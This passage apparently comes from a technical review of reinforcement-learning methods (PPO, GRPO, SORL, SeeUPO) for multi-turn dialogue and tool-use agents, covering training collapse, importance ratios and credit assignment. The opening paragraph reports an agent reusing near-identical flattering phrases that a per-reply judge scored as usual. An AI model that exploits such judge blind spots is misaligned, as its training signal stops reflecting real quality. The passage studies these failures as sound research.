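Repetition within a conversation needs a separate check. In the MICA conversation about parallel parking, the agent calls one thing "more moving than any external success" and, two replies later, calls another "more precious than any external success". The judge gave both replies its usual score. One conversation can't show that training caused the habit, but it shows that a judge that scores each reply can miss it. Zhu and colleagues instruct their simulator to make a strategy less effective after its second or third use, which discourages repetition with one user but doesn't discourage using the same opening with every user.

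### When the model moves away from its samples

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of conversations, so the model drifts away from the version that produced them. Clipping normally limits the effect of this drift, but it doesn't apply to a token that has become more probable and has a negative advantage. If the token's probability has risen from 1% to 20%, the ratio of new to old probability is 20, and the push to lower it is 20 times its normal size.

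Li and colleagues examined a failed PPO run with a 7-billion-parameter search agent. At steps 243 and 247, the ratios for tokens that only marked the output format varied widely. Between steps 250 and 300, the critic's advantages also became erratic, the share of valid searches fell sharply, the gradient exploded and success collapsed.

The SORL paper argues that token-level importance ratios don't suit tasks where the meaningful action is a whole turn. Its version of PPO uses one ratio per turn, the geometric mean of the turn's token ratios. If one token in a 50-token reply has a ratio of 20 and the others have a ratio of 1, the ratio for the reply is only 1.06. Using turn-level ratios reduced the gradient norm by several orders of magnitude, but the norm still spiked to 1,000 to 2,000, and there were still sharp drops in success.

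SORL's second part measures the norm of the gradient that clipping removed. If that norm is above 1, SORL divides the whole update by it, so batches that no longer match the model have less influence. With both parts, PPO avoided its late collapse on two search benchmarks, in results averaged over three runs. GRPO also became stable with the second part alone, so mismatched token ratios can't be the only problem. In a maths test with three seeds, PPO declined late even with ordinary limits on gradient size.

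When all tokens in a reply share one ratio, they also share their average advantage. This would largely cancel token-level credit like VETTA's, whose token adjustments average to zero within each reply. A developer may have to choose between a shared ratio and this kind of token-level credit.

None of SORL's tests involved dialogue, but the mismatch can occur there too. For example, CTC-GRPO combines reply-level advantages with token-level ratios, although Zhu and colleagues report no such collapse in the full method. MICA's published objective has no ratios and assumes fresh conversations for each update. This should avoid the problem, but it also means reusing less data.

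### What SeeUPO's guarantee covers

Hu and colleagues prove that the errors from GRPO's fixed baseline cancel on average in plain REINFORCE without discounting. With PPO-style clipping, the errors may not cancel, because clipping removes the contributions of some replies but not others. GRPO therefore has no general guarantee that each update improves the model, even with unlimited data.

SeeUPO keeps the group average but updates one turn at a time, starting with the last. After each update, it multiplies the conversation's advantage by the ratio of the updated reply's new probability to its old one, and uses the result to train the reply before it. If training makes a good follow-up 10% more probable, the advantage of the question that led to it also grows by 10%, so the question's credit reflects how the agent will now use the answer. These factors compound over turns, so if seven later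 replies each became 20% more probable, the first reply's advantage would be 3.6 times as large.

Hu and colleagues prove that this reverse order leads to the best possible policy, given bounded rewards, exact advantages and a separate policy for each turn. In practice, one model writes every reply, so training an early turn also changes the later ones. Hu and colleagues argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently at different turns. The proof also requires that the agent's replies determine everything after the opening, so it doesn't cover a user whose answers depend on chance or hidden feelings.

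The proof for plain REINFORCE may be more useful for dialogue. It assumes that rewards are not discounted. Hu and colleagues say this condition is hard to meet over many turns, but an eight-turn conversation with a single score at the end meets it easily.

They tested SeeUPO on two tool-use benchmarks. The table gives average success with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
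| PPO | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 42.4% |
| SeeUPO, last turn first | 60.8% |
| SeeUPO, first turn first | 55.2% |
| SeeUPO, random order | 42.3% |
| SeeUPO, last turn first, dividing by each group's spread | 60.3% |
| SeeUPO, last turn first, no division | 47.1% |

In the SeeUPO experiments, a guarantee of steady improvement was a poor predictor of performance. The full method divides advantages by their spread over the whole batch, which preserves the guarantee. Dividing by each group's spread breaks the guarantee but worked almost as well. Omitting the division is the cleanest choice in theory but did much worse. SeeUPO's general theorem also guarantees steady improvement for any update order, yet random order did no better than GRPO.

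With an older Qwen model, GRPO collapsed on one of the two benchmarks, as did GSPO, a variant with one ratio per sequence. SeeUPO didn't collapse in any of its four main tests, though it took about 1.5 times as long to train as GRPO. The published scores average four attempts at each task and don't show how much results vary between training runs.

### Failures and remedies by method family

PPO without reasoning collapsed in RLVER. In Turn-PPO's tests, PPO kept training in several settings where GRPO crashed. On clarifying questions, results varied widely across seeds for GRPO and ArCHer but not for BACE, which had more information about the task.

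| Family | Known failures | Remedies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared score | Near-ties amplify noise; outputs become repetitive; success collapses late | Floor on the spread; filtering out low-spread tasks; shrinking heavily clipped updates | One dialogue run supports the floor; support for the others comes from games, tool use and maths |
| Separate advantage for each reply | Outlying immediate rewards cause gradient spikes; uncentred credit leads to late decline | Combining immediate rewards with returns; centring within each conversation | Direct evidence from emotional support, with three seeds for MICA's test scores and single runs for CTC-GRPO |
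| Learned critic | Erratic advantages and large token ratios lead to collapse | One prediction and one ratio per reply; shrinking heavily clipped updates | Three-run averages for search agents; little testing in dialogue |
| Two-level methods | Moving targets for the critic; sensitivity to sparse rewards and to the weight on token credit | Delayed copies of the critic; reply-level credit alone where token credit is unreliable | Mostly games and tool use, often with one training run; five seeds for ArCHer on clarifying questions |
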